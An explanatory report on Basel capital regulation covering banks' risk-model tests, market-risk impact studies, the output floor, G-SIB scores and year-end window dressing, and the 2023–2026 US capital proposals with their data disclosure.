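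To see how much this affected capital ratios, the Committee recalculated each bank's ratio using the median risk weight for each borrower. Suppose a bank has capital of 100 and RWA of 1,000, so its ratio is 10%. Governments, banks and companies account for 400 of its RWA, and its risk weights for them average 20% below the median. At the median weights, the 400 becomes 500 (400/0.8), total RWA becomes 1,100, and the ratio falls to 9.1%.

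Starting from a ratio of 10%, 22 of the 32 banks would have stayed within one percentage point of it. The largest fall would have been 2.2 points and the largest rise 1.8. Only two banks would have lost more than one point. The other eight outliers would have gained more than one point, because they had been more cautious than the median. These loans made up about 40% of the banks' RWA for credit risk. If the banks had differed as much on the rest, the effects would have been about two and a half times as large, but the Committee warned against assuming this because banks have more data on loans such as mortgages.

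The Committee published a separate result for each bank but identified banks only by region. One table shows how many borrowers each bank had rated, with the banks labelled by region and number. A bank could find its own row from its counts, and a well-informed rival might guess some of the others, since only seven banks were North American. To protect the banks further, the Committee did not ask how much they had lent to each borrower, so it had to treat all loans as equal in size. This made the estimated effect on any one bank's capital ratio less reliable.

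The test can't show which bank is right, because nobody knows the true risk of loans that so rarely default. Suppose a bank has made 1,000 one-year loans without a single default. The true default rate could easily be 0.05%, but even at 0.3%, six times as high, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no defaults. The median estimate is no more reliable if most banks share the same optimistic assumption. An unusual result in a common test, whether of banks' models or of AI models, is mainly a reason to investigate. Supervisors visited 12 of the banks to ask about their unusual results.

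The European Banking Authority (EBA) still uses hypothetical portfolios to compare banks' market risk models. EBA (2026) covers the 2025 round, including the national supervisors' assessments.

### Impact studies of the market risk rules

Meanwhile, the Committee was rewriting the rules for trading in a project called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. The financial crisis had exposed a weakness in VaR, which doesn't measure how large the losses are in the worst 1% of cases. A position that loses 5 in those cases can have the same VaR as one that loses 500. The new rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. Banks also need extra capital for "non-modellable" risks, for which they have too few real market prices to build a reliable model.

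In 2014, the Committee tested draft market risk rules by having 41 banks from 13 countries apply them to identical portfolios. Its *Analysis of the trading book hypothetical portfolio exercise* (2014) found that, with the old multiplier, the main risk measure for the broadest portfolio would rise by 62% on average. The exercise was probably more useful for finding unclear instructions. For one portfolio, the answers fell into two clusters, apparently because banks had read the terms of a contract in two ways. Nobody would have noticed this in a study of real portfolios, because every bank's answer would have been different anyway.

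Nearly every submission contained one or two odd values. The analysts threw out two submissions as unreliable but kept most other outliers, because they could rarely prove they were mistakes.

The Committee then used banks' real portfolios. The table shows the estimated change in market risk capital, which is only a small part of total capital.

| Date of publication | Rules tested | Date of data | Weighted average | Median bank |
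|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Proposals | December 2014 | +74% | +18% |
| January 2016 | Standard as adopted | June 2015 | +40% | +22% |
| January 2019 | Revised standard | December 2017 | +22% | +16% |

Missing and faulty data shrank the sample for the first estimate. According to the Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2015), 78 banks took part voluntarily, but only 44 sent usable figures for the headline result, and only 31 gave good-quality data on the new standardised approach. To compare that approach with internal models, the analysts recalculated part of each bank's answer and dropped any bank whose own figure differed from theirs by more than 10%. That left nine banks for the comparison of total requirements.

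The 74% also depended heavily on one bank, without which the weighted average was 39%. That bank's requirement must have risen by about 390% if it had a tenth of the sample's market risk capital, or about 210% if it had a fifth. A third of the banks would have needed less capital than before.

Publishing an average with and without one bank also weakens that bank's anonymity. The Committee charted the change for each bank without naming any. Anyone able to read the highest value off the chart could use it with the two averages to calculate that bank's share of the sample's market risk capital, which might be enough to guess its name.

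Before the Committee adopted the standard, banks and regulators disagreed about which statistic to use, according to *FRTB*, a report by Risk.net. The median describes a typical bank, but it hardly changes if a few very large banks need far more capital. The weighted average is the relevant figure for a promise about total capital in the system, even though one bank can distort it.

Basel Committee (2016) announced the 40% estimate together with the new standard, which was due to start in January 2019. The Committee later delayed the start by three years and made the rules milder. It cut the standardised risk weights for interest rates by 30% and for foreign exchange by 50%, to keep overall requirements "broadly consistent" with what it had originally expected.

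Later data suggest that the 40% figure was too low. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) gives market risk's share of total RWA for 37 banks at the end of 2017 as 4.4% under the old rules, 7.2% under the 2016 standard and 5.3% under the revised one. If all other RWA stay the same, a move from 4.4% to 7.2% means that market risk RWA rise by about 70%. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check, but banks had some reason to complain that the 2016 standard would raise capital requirements by more than the Committee had announced.

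The 2019 estimate is not very reliable either. The Committee acknowledged that it had calibrated the rules using "a limited set of data", because banks had not yet built the systems to calculate the new requirements. For non-modellable risks, it replaced each bank's own figure with the sample median, then cut that median by 60%, its estimate of the effect of the revisions. Some of the apparent fall in cost between 2016 and 2019 therefore comes from an assumption about the new rules that no bank had yet tested.

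### The industry's parallel studies

Three trade associations, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), ran their own study with much the same data. ISDA, GFMA and IIF (2015) combined the answers that 28 banks had submitted to the Committee that October and named every bank, including Goldman Sachs, HSBC and UBS. Confidentiality limited what the Committee could publish, but it evidently did not stop the banks from giving their own submissions to lobby groups.

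The associations found that the new standardised approach would require 4.2 times the banks' current market risk capital. A single charge on the face value of contracts with unusual risks accounted for 47% of the new requirement. Without it, the multiple would have been about 2.2.

A month later, the Committee published its much lower average of 74%. O'Malia (2015), writing as head of ISDA, explained the difference in *Basel's FRTB QIS*. The Committee had used December 2014 data and an earlier draft, which did not yet contain the charge on unusual risks. The associations had used June 2015 data and a later draft.

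The two results also measure different things. The 4.2 figure shows how much capital banks would need if they had to use the standardised approach for everything, while the 74% figure also reflects their use of internal models. Under the new rules, a supervisor can withdraw a single trading desk's permission to use a model, so the capital requirement depends on how many desks keep that permission. The later industry studies therefore gave ranges.

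| Study | Banks | Market risk capital compared with current level |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, January 2016 | not stated in the announcement | 1.4 times |
| Industry, April 2016 | 21 | 1.5 to 2.4 times |
| Industry, July 2017 | 30 | 1.6 to 2.5 times |

The industry figures come from ISDA (2016) and ISDA (2017). The low end of the 2016 study's range was close to the Committee's estimate. But *FRTB packs bigger-than-expected capital punch*, a Risk.net report on the study, compared the upper figure of 2.4 with the regulators' 40%. Much of that gap came from what each side assumed about permission to use models, though readers could easily conclude that the two sides disagreed about the arithmetic. The Committee's 2019 estimate assumed that banks would keep all their existing permissions, which probably made it too low.

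The dispute continued after the revision. Another Risk.net report, *Revealed*, described an unpublished ISDA study that put the increase at about three times the Committee's new estimate. Outsiders had little way to judge which estimate was right. After the 2015 study, FedFin complained in *Gazing into the QIS Abyss* that the Committee had not provided the data needed to check the industry's warnings about mortgage-backed securities.

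### How a bank can gain by overstating a cost

An impact study gives banks a reason to exaggerate when the regulator has a target for the total. Suppose banks need 100 of capital under the old rules and the Committee wants them to have 120. A draft rule would really require 150, but the banks report 180. The Committee multiplies all the risk weights by 120/180, or two-thirds, and believes it has hit its target. The true requirement is then two-thirds of 150, which is 100, so the banks have avoided the whole increase. (All these numbers are invented.)

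One bank acting alone gains much less. A bank with 2% of the sample's capital that exaggerates by a fifth raises the total by only 0.4%, and it risks trouble with its supervisor. Exaggeration has the most effect when the bank is very large or when many banks exaggerate in the same direction. They can do this without conspiring, since a trade association can circulate its own reading of an unclear rule.

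Honest banks may also overstate the cost. A bank that hasn't yet collected the price data to show that it can model a risk may have to report the risk as non-modellable, which costs more. Once the rule is in force, the bank will have a strong reason to find the data, and its estimate would then turn out too high.

The Committee's best defence was to recalculate banks' answers from the underlying data, as it did in 2015. But strict checks also exclude some banks from the sample, and nine banks are too few to represent the industry. The identical-portfolio tests offer another check, because a bank whose model gives typical results on a common portfolio would have to explain a highly unusual estimate for its own.

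None of the published studies proves that banks exaggerated on purpose. The Committee's later data imply a rise of about 70%, within the industry's range of 50% to 140%, which suggests that the associations didn't simply make their warnings up. This only weakly supports the warnings, though, because both sides relied on figures that the banks had calculated. Reports under the final rules would be a better test, but banks in the European Union were still using the old market risk rules in June 2025.

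### The output floor

The Committee had planned to deal with excessive differences in RWA by the end of 2016, in particular by putting floors under the results of internal models, as A&O Shearman reported at the time. Its members took until December 2017 to agree. Under the output floor they adopted, a bank's total RWA can't be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give:

RWA = the larger of (RWA from the bank's models) and (72.5% × standardised RWA)

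Suppose three banks each hold the invented bank's portfolio, with standardised RWA of 600. The floor is 435 for all of them, but their models give different results.

| Bank | RWA from models | RWA with the floor | Minimum capital (8%) before | Minimum capital (8%) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 435 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| B | 420 | 435 | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| C | 480 | 480 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Before the floor applies, bank C needs a third more capital than bank A. Afterwards it needs only 10% more. If bank A's model was too optimistic, the smaller gap is an improvement. If bank A really has safer customers, the floor makes it hold 21% more capital than its risks justify.

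The floor also changes how much each new loan adds to RWA. While the floor binds, a further 100 of mortgages with a standardised weight of 50% adds 36 to bank A's RWA, whatever its model estimates. A further 100 of corporate loans with a weight of 100% adds 72.5, whether the borrower is very safe or risky. The bank therefore has some reason to lend to the riskier company, which pays more interest. The leverage ratio makes this incentive stronger.

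A floor narrows differences between banks only if they can't influence it through their own estimates. In the second trading-book test, the existing floor for complex credit products varied more between banks than any of the models did, because banks calculated it from their own estimates of default and loss. The output floor avoids this by using the standardised approach.

The 2017 package also stopped banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for loans to other banks and large companies. This fits the banking-book test, where removing differences in loss given default reduced the spread of risk weights more than removing differences in the probability of default.

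### No significant increase, on average

The Committee had promised not to raise overall capital requirements significantly. In 2016 an industry statement, AFME's *GFMA, IIF and ISDA statement on the Fundamental Review*, contrasted this promise with the 40% rise in requirements for trading. The Committee published its cumulative impact study with the final package on 7 December 2017. The study covered 248 banks, using data from the end of 2015. The Committee summarised the result as no significant increase overall, "although effects vary among banks".

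The effects in Europe were much larger. The EBA's *Ad hoc cumulative impact assessment of the Basel reform package* (2017) used data from the same date and found that minimum required Tier 1 capital would rise by 12.9%. (The components below don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Contribution to the change, EU banks | All 88 banks | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk rules | +5.3% | +6.0% | +0.3% |
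| Operational risk rules | +2.5% | +2.7% | +0.8% |
| Output floor | +6.6% | +6.9% | +4.2% |
| Leverage ratio | –1.6% | –1.6% | –1.3% |
| Total | +12.9% | +14.1% | +3.9% |

The output floor accounted for about half of the increase. Regulation Tomorrow reported that it would constrain 20.5% of the EU banks in the sample, because their models alone would produce RWA below the floor. In the data for June 2012, the earlier floors that the Committee introduced with Basel II had a material effect only in Europe, which suggests that many European banks' models had reduced RWA substantially.

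The two studies' results differed partly because they defined current RWA differently. Some EU banks were still subject to the old floors, which the Committee counted in current RWA and the EBA did not. When the EBA included them, the increase fell from 12.9% to 11.4%, because the new floor was then partly replacing an old one.

That still leaves a large gap between the European and global figures. Suppose EU banks accounted for 30% of the required capital in a global sample (an invented share). If their requirement rises by 11.4% and the global total doesn't change, the requirement for all other banks must fall by about 4.9% on average. Regulators can therefore keep a promise about the global total even if requirements rise substantially in one region and fall in another.

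The EBA thought its own figures significantly overstated the effect. Only 88 of its 149 banks had supplied enough data, and their answers were based on the proposals as they stood in April 2016. The EBA adjusted the answers to fit the final package but could not measure several late concessions, such as a lower assumed loss on some corporate loans. Economists at the Dutch bank ING (2017) thought the package was somewhat milder than banks had feared.

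A later EBA study, using data from the end of 2017, put the increase at 16.7%, according to RegTech Analyst. The study also covered the stricter 2016 version of the new market risk rules, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable.

### Where the 72.5% came from

No published calculation appears to lead to 72.5%, and how the Committee arrived at it is open to dispute. The number matters a good deal to a bank that the floor constrains. Bank A's RWA would be 420 with a 70% floor and 450 with a 75% floor, so the higher floor would raise its capital requirement by about 7%.

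The Committee may have chosen the floor by working backwards from its promise, as it did with the 1.06 scaling factor. But it could also adjust many other numbers in the package, including the standardised risk weights and the limits on banks' own estimates. A lower floor with tighter limits could have produced the same total, so the promise alone doesn't explain why the Committee chose 72.5%.

The 2013 tests don't lead to 72.5% either, because they measured how far banks' risk weights were from the median bank's, while the floor limits how far a bank's total risk-weighted assets can fall below the standardised approach. The Committee would still have had to decide how much of that gap to allow for safer customers and how much to treat as optimism.

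The 72.5% figure also looks like a compromise. It is exactly halfway between 70% and 75%, and countries whose banks rely heavily on models had reason to want a lower floor. This is a guess from the number, but a compromise would be unsurprising in a body that decides by consensus.

To judge the choice of 72.5%, outsiders would need the change in total capital, by region, at several levels of the floor. The EBA came closest to providing this when it charted the share of EU banks that the rules would constrain at each step of the Committee's five-year phase-in, which started at 50%. The chart stops at 72.5%, so it does not show how a stricter floor would have affected banks.

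## Published scores for the largest banks, and year-end window dressing

The Basel Committee normally publishes only aggregates, but it names the largest banks and publishes figures for each when it scores how much the financial system depends on them. A bank with a high enough score becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold extra Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) capital. Most of the public figures describe a single day that banks know in advance, so banks can shrink for that day. The Committee had to collect confidential data to find out how much they were doing so.

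### How a bank gets its score

The score combines 13 indicators in five categories, each with a weight of 20%.

| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, as in the leverage ratio |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, liabilities to them, securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets in custody for clients, underwriting, trading volume |
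| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, assets that are hard to value, securities held for trading or sale |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks:

indicator score = bank's amount / sample total × 10,000

The result is a market share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 1% of the sample's activity in every indicator has a score of 100. The sample consists of the 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. A bank therefore can't work out its score from its own books, and its score can rise because other banks have shrunk.

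Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree directly instead of through an exchange. The indicator counts their notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments, which is usually far larger than the sum at risk. Suppose a large bank has €30 trillion of these contracts and the sample has €600 trillion (both figures are invented). The bank's share is 5%, so its indicator score is 500. The indicator's weight is one-fifteenth, so it adds 33 points to the bank's total score. If the other 12 indicators add 200, the total is 233.

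The total then determines the surcharge, according to these "buckets" from Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*.

| Score | Extra CET1, as a share of RWA |
|---|---|
| Below 130 | none |
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

If the bank has risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, its score of 233 means a surcharge of €7.5 billion. At 229 the surcharge would be only €5 billion, but a fall from 329 to 233 would not have reduced it, because both scores are in the same bucket. National supervisors can move a bank to a different bucket with the Committee's approval, but the criteria are stricter for moving a bank down than for moving it up.

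### What outsiders can check

Banks supply the data and national authorities validate them. The Committee then publishes the sample totals, every sample bank's indicators, the cut-off score and the bucket thresholds (Basel Committee, 2025). Any bank with total exposures above €200 billion must also publish its own 13 indicators, even if it is outside the sample. Anyone can therefore repeat the calculation in a spreadsheet, which they cannot do for the impact studies.

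Journalists use the published scores to report on individual banks and countries. After the latest assessment, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reported that BNP Paribas's surcharge would rise to 2% and MUFG's would fall to 1%. *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores* (Mok, 2026) found that Chinese banks' combined score had passed that of American banks for the first time. *ABN Amro's returns drives surge in G-Sib trading metric* (Buttle, 2026) traced 78% of the annual increase in one measure of trading volume to ABN Amro. By contrast, outsiders could only guess which bank had nearly doubled the average increase in the 2015 study of market risk.

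The Committee can probably publish these figures safely because they describe how large and connected a bank is. News that a bank has many derivatives is much less likely to start a run than news that it is short of capital. Publication is also more useful here, because each bank's requirement depends on every other bank's figures.

### Shrinking for the reporting date

Three of the indicators (payments, underwriting and trading volume) measure activity over a whole year. The other ten measure amounts outstanding, which banks have reported as of the last day of the financial year. A bank can lower these amounts by letting contracts expire in December and replacing them in January, a practice called window dressing. In the example, the bank cuts its derivatives by a fifth for the reporting date.

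| | Rest of the year | Reporting date |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's derivatives | €30 trillion | €24 trillion |
| Sample total | €600 trillion | €594 trillion |
| Points from derivatives | 33 | 27 |
| Points from other indicators | 200 | 200 |
| Total score | 233 | 227 |
| Surcharge | €7.5 billion | €5 billion |

The bank saves €2.5 billion of capital for a year, although it is as important to the system in February as it was in November. Its competitors' scores rise slightly because the sample total has fallen. For another bank with €60 trillion of derivatives, the increase is 0.7 points. If every bank cut its derivatives by a fifth, their shares of the total would stay the same, so no bank would gain.

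Window dressing can also disrupt markets, because clients may find it harder to trade when several large banks pull back in the same week. The Committee called the practice "unacceptable" in 2018, when it was dealing with a similar problem in the leverage ratio.

### Separating window dressing from an ordinary December

A bank's derivatives may fall at the end of December for reasons other than an attempt to lower its score. Markets are quiet over the holidays, and several other rules and charges, including some bank levies and stress tests, also depend on year-end figures.

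To separate these causes, Naylor, Corrias and Welz used data the Committee collected in a confidential impact study in 2023. The quarterly data cover 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to mid-2022. In mid-2022, these banks had €618 trillion of the world's €632 trillion of over-the-counter derivatives. The researchers could work with the data only at the Bank for International Settlements.

They compared banks that were usually no more than 40 points below a bucket threshold with all the others. The holidays and the other year-end rules should affect both groups, but only the first has much to lose from a slightly higher score. They also compared the years before and after 2016, when the surcharges began to take effect. This method is called difference-in-differences. If, for example, the first group's year-end fall grew from 5% to 13% while the other group's stayed at 5%, the extra 8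 percentage points would be due to the surcharge.

The results were close to that illustration. Before 2016, both groups' derivatives fell by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the fall among the 15 banks just below a threshold grew to more than 20% in 2019 and was still nearly 15% in 2021, while the fall among the other 55 banks changed little. After adjusting for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimated the extra fall at 8 percentage points. Those 15 banks had €351 trillion of derivatives, so the extra fall was roughly €30 trillion, or about 5% of the world total.

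That is about half of the year-end fall in derivatives. The average fall across all 70 banks since 2016 was 9%, and 9% of €618 trillion is €56 trillion. The other half presumably comes from the holidays, other rules and ordinary business.

### How far to trust the estimate

The study's formula for the year-end fall, as printed, seems to double the fall. It adds the gap between September and December to the gap between March and December, then divides by the average of September and March. If a bank shrinks from 100 in September to 90 in December and returns to 100 in March, the formula gives 20%, although the bank shrank by 10%. If the study used the formula as printed, the true effect would be about €15 trillion instead of €30 trillion.

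The study also tried three measures without this doubling, which gave extra falls of 6, 6 and 8 points. On a total of €351 trillion of derivatives, that implies an effect of about €21 trillion to €28 trillion. A later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives the effect as 3% to 5% of global activity, which fits this range better than a flat 5%. The finding that the surcharge explains about half of the fall is less sensitive to the problem, because any doubling would affect both the fall due to the surcharge and the total fall.

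The choice of which banks count as close to a threshold matters more.

| Position relative to a threshold | Extra year-end fall |
|---|---|
| 40 points below to exactly on it | 8 points |
| 30 points below to exactly on it | 12 points |
| 25 below to 5 above | 8 points |
| 25 below to 25 above | 4 points, not statistically significant |
| 20 below to 15 above | 0 points |

The effect disappears when the group includes many banks above the line, even though a bank 5 points above a threshold has a lot to gain from shrinking. The study suggests that such banks expect their supervisor to move them back up. Another explanation is that some banks that would have been just above the line shrink enough to get under it, so the data show them as just below.

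If so, the groups partly reflect the behaviour the study set out to measure, which could make the estimate too high. The researchers also chose the 40-point range after looking at a chart of the same data. But they point out that banks moved in and out of the range (only seven were in it in 2021), which would make the estimate too low.

Cutting derivatives alone also lowers a bank's score by only a few points. The 15 banks held an average of €23 trillion in derivatives each, which adds about 25 points to a score. Cutting that by a fifth would lower a typical bank's score by about 5 points, too little to get it under a threshold 20 points away. Banks may also have been cutting other indicators, or leaving a margin because they couldn't predict the sample totals. The study looked for the same pattern in repos, which are short-term loans secured on securities and count towards several indicators.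 It found an extra fall of 13 points, but this was only marginally significant.

The evidence that the surcharge causes window dressing in derivatives is fairly strong, mainly because the two groups behaved alike before 2016. The size of the effect is much less certain.

### Averaging over the year

The Basel Committee published a proposed remedy on 7 March 2024, the same day as the study. Under *Global systemically important banks* (2024), banks would report averages over the year for the ten indicators that measure amounts outstanding. The Committee asked for views on averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end values, and preferred daily ones.

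Suppose the bank normally has €30 trillion of derivatives and can cut them to €24 trillion for five working days at a time, in a year of 250 working days.

| Method | Reported figure if it shrinks only at year-end | If it shrinks at every month-end |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | €24.0 trillion | €24.0 trillion |
| Quarter-end average | €28.5 trillion | €24.0 trillion |
| Month-end average | €29.5 trillion | €24.0 trillion |
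| Daily average | €29.9 trillion | €28.6 trillion |

Averaging quarter-end or month-end figures would make window dressing more expensive, since the bank would have to turn business away more often. But a determined bank could still do it, and might then disrupt markets up to twelve times a year. With a daily average, a bank could report €24 trillion only if it had €24 trillion on an average day, so it would really have to be smaller.

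Experience with the leverage ratio supports this. EU banks could calculate it from their quarter-end positions, while banks in some other jurisdictions had to use daily averages. Naylor and colleagues review earlier research which found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the other banks did.

Daily averages are more work for banks. The Basel Committee tried to limit that work by asking for one submission a year, containing the calculated average but not the 250 daily figures behind it. Banks would also send month-end or quarter-end averages so that supervisors could check the data. Some assets have no market price and are hard to value every day, so the Committee was willing to consider less frequent averages for the indicators that include them. But it warned that banks might then shift their window dressing to those indicators. It also considered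 requiring daily averages only from G-SIBs and banks near the 130-point cut-off.

In a joint response with GFMA and ISDA, IIF (2024) disputed the need for the proposal and did not accept that it was "founded on robust evidence" of window dressing. The objection is reasonable for repos. For derivatives, critics would have to explain why banks just below a threshold, and not their peers, began to shrink more at year-end once the surcharges started. Outsiders could not rerun the analysis, but the associations could have asked their members for the same quarterly figures, as they did with the market risk data in 2015. According to GFMA, the associations also wanted the new rule to be a minimum standard and asked countries to wait for the Committee to finish before settling their own averaging rules.

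### The amendments of October 2026

The Committee published its final amendments on window dressing on 16 October 2026, more than two and a half years after it proposed them, together with a consultation on the wider scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026). The start date proposed in 2024 was 1 January 2027, with the first averages covering 2026. During 2026, banks would have reported both year-end values and, as best they could, averages. More than nine months of that year had passed when the final text appeared, so a bank that had waited for it would have had to reconstruct most of its daily figures.

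The review of the method could also reduce the number of banks that report. In *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, Walker (2026) wrote that raising the threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion would remove 60% of the banks that disclose their indicators without being in the main sample. This implies that about 16 of 40 would remain.

This would save the banks some work without directly changing anyone's score, because the sample totals exclude those banks. But outsiders would lose comparable figures for two dozen large banks and find it harder to notice a bank growing towards the size at which it joins the sample.

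### What the year-end figures could not reveal

In the published data, a bank that cuts its derivatives to €24 trillion every December looks the same as one that has €24 trillion all year. Outsiders could see that a bank's score was just below a threshold, but not whether the bank had shrunk to get there. Even if every published figure were accurate and the national authority had checked it, the score would still understate the importance of a bank that had shrunk for December. A similar problem could arise if an AI developer knew in advance when its models would be measured.

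Researchers had found signs of window dressing in quarterly data from the EU and the United States. One study estimated that window dressing had lowered the capital requirements of up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, including three that avoided becoming G-SIBs. But these studies covered fewer banks or fewer years than the Committee could. It could ask nearly all the world's largest banks for the same figures, going back to before the surcharges existed. The early years were especially valuable because they were needed to rule out the possibility that banks just below a threshold had always shrunk more in December.

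Banks can cut repos within days, and even quarterly data don't show what happens between quarter-ends. This may be why the results for repos were weak. An earlier study using daily transactions found that G-SIBs close to a threshold reduced certain repos in the last four days of the year, but it covered only six G-SIBs.

Confidentiality also limited what the researchers could publish here. Because the scores are public, readers could have identified a bank from its exact distance to a threshold, so the researchers removed the numbers from the axes of some charts. The Committee could avoid this problem in future by publishing each bank's year-end value beside its average for the year. Outsiders could then see which banks still shrink in December, without anyone releasing daily data.

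## The United States data collection of 2023–2024 and the demand for publication

The Basel Committee's members decide how much of its evidence to publish. American regulators have less freedom, because the law requires them to explain a proposed rule to the public and take comments on it. This duty became a problem in 2023, when they proposed to adopt the final Basel III rules and the banks objected that outsiders could not check the estimated cost.

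### The proposal of July 2023

On 27 July 2023, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed new capital rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Each bank would have calculated its RWA under both the existing standardised approach and a new "expanded risk-based approach", and used the higher figure, according to a staff memo from the FDIC (2023). The new approach was also standardised and was meant to reduce the use of internal models, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

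The agencies estimated that the affected banks' CET1 requirements would rise by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. They made this estimate before collecting data designed for the proposal. Outsiders could not see all the existing data, because parts of two standard reports, on internal models and on market risk, are confidential.

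Banks and their trade associations complained that they could not test the 16% figure. Center Forward (2024), an American policy group, listed the "seeming absence of supporting evidence and data" among the reasons for widespread criticism from Federal Reserve governors and lawmakers in both parties. Petrou (2023), a financial policy analyst, told a House committee that a total could mislead even if it was correct. She argued that the proposals might not reduce the total supply of credit but would change who lent and who could borrow.

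### What the law requires

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an American agency to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and answer the important comments when it explains the final rule. A court can strike down a rule if the agency skipped a step or failed to justify its choice.

The Act does not expressly tell agencies to publish their data. But in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. It is hard to criticise an estimate without seeing what went into it. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, objected in 2008 that this requirement had no basis in the Act's text. The banks therefore had a serious legal argument, but it was not certain to succeed. It is also unclear how much an agency must publish when the data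 belong to private firms. A summary might be enough.

### Collecting the data after proposing the rule

The Federal Reserve launched a special data collection on 20 October 2023, twelve weeks after the proposal. It had announced the collection in July, and it promised to publish summaries (Federal Reserve, 2023). On the same day, the agencies extended the deadline for comments from 30 November to 16 January 2024. The banks' data were also due on 16 January, so nobody could use the results in a comment. Free Writings (2023), a blog by the law firm Mayer Brown, reported the news under the heading "cart before horse".

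The agencies proposed the rule before collecting the data because banks can't calculate what a rule would require until it has been written. However, the agencies could have planned a second round of comments after the data arrived.

The collection used the Federal Reserve's voluntary Policy Impact Survey. Under the survey's terms, the Federal Reserve may keep answers confidential and may cite aggregates, but it must tell banks before publishing their individual data. Of the 37 banking organisations covered by the 2023 proposal, 32 sent substantially complete data. These 32 held 95% of the group's assets, according to the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026). All but one reported their balance sheets as of 30 June 2023, and the other used the third quarter. The agencies filled some gaps with their own estimates.

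### From a 16% increase to a cut

In 2024 the Federal Reserve planned a milder version, but the agencies never issued it as a full proposal. On 19 March 2026 they replaced the 2023 plan with three new proposals. One would apply the final Basel III rules mainly to the largest banks, another would revise the standardised approach for the rest, and the third would change the G-SIB surcharge.

| Plan | Estimated change in CET1 requirements | Banks |
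|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | +16% | Affected banks above $100 billion |
| 2024 | +9% | G-SIBs |
| March 2026, Basel III and surcharge proposals | –2.4% | Eight G-SIBs and one other large bank |
| The same, with changes to leverage rules and stress tests | –4.8% | The same nine |
| March 2026, standardised approach | –3.0% | Other banks above $100 billion |
| March 2026, standardised approach | –7.8% | Smaller banks |

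The first two figures come from EconoTimes, the 2.4% comes from EY, and the 4.8%, worth about $42.1 billion, comes from Mondaq. The last two are in the Federal Register. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* puts the cut for the other banks above $100 billion at 5.2% instead of 3.0%, presumably because the 5.2% also includes changes outside the standardised approach.

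Subtracting one row from another doesn't show how much the new data mattered, because the rules and the groups of banks changed too. To isolate the effect of the data, the agencies would have to apply the 2023 rule to both the old and the new data. Suppose that rule gave an increase of 16% with the old data and 13% with the new, and the 2026 rule then gave a cut of 5% (the 13% and 5% are invented). The data would account for 3 percentage points of the change and policy for 18. The headline figures don't include such a comparison, though the agencies were well placed to publish one because banks had filled in the template for the 2023 rule.

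Even so, the switch from an increase to a cut must be largely due to policy. Suppose the invented bank has RWA of 600 under the existing standardised approach and 560 under the expanded one. The 2023 proposal would have made it use 600, whatever the data showed. Under the 2026 proposal, the largest banks would use only the expanded approach, so this bank would use 560, a cut of 6.7%.

The agencies made other choices that lowered the total. They changed the charge for operational risk partly because banks had complained that stress tests already covered the same losses, according to Moore & Van Allen. They also required fewer banks to use the expanded approach, as Sullivan & Cromwell note. The standardised proposal would lower the risk weight from 100% to 95% for corporate loans and to 90% for most consumer loans.

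Evidence can persuade a regulator to change a rule, and the agencies attribute some of the new risk weights to their analysis of different types of lending. But the evidence did not persuade everyone who could see it. The Federal Reserve approved the proposals by six votes to one, and Michael Barr, who had led its work on the 2023 plan, voted against them.

An estimate also depends on the method used. The standardised proposal would make banks above $100 billion count unrealised gains and losses on certain securities in their capital. Since 2015, the total for these banks has ranged from a gain of $16 billion to a loss of $112 billion. The agencies used the average from 1996 to 2025, a loss of $11.5 billion, which is equivalent to raising CET1 requirements by 3.1%. If they had used the worst date, the effect would have been nearly ten times as large, about 30%. A long-run average is reasonable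 for a permanent rule, but readers should know how much the estimate depends on that choice. Here they can work it out, because the agencies explained the calculation and took the data from reports that banks file every quarter.

### What the agencies published

The Federal Reserve released aggregate data from the special collection together with the March 2026 proposals, 26 months after the banks' deadline. The public had until 18 June to comment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026).

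The main file is a spreadsheet laid out like the template that banks filled in. Almost every cell gives the sum of the banks' answers, and two give an average. The Federal Reserve withheld or altered figures in four ways:

- It left a cell blank if fewer than four banks had reported an amount other than zero.
- It also left a cell blank if a few banks were so large that the others hardly affected the sum.
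- It removed some other cells that readers could have used to work out the missing ones.
- It rounded dollar amounts to the nearest $100 million and other figures to two decimal places.

The third step is necessary because readers could otherwise work out a hidden number by subtraction. If a total is 500 and two of its three parts are 300 and 150, the missing part is 50. To hide it, the Federal Reserve has to hide another number as well. The rule about very large banks probably removes the most detail from trading, where a few firms do much of the business.

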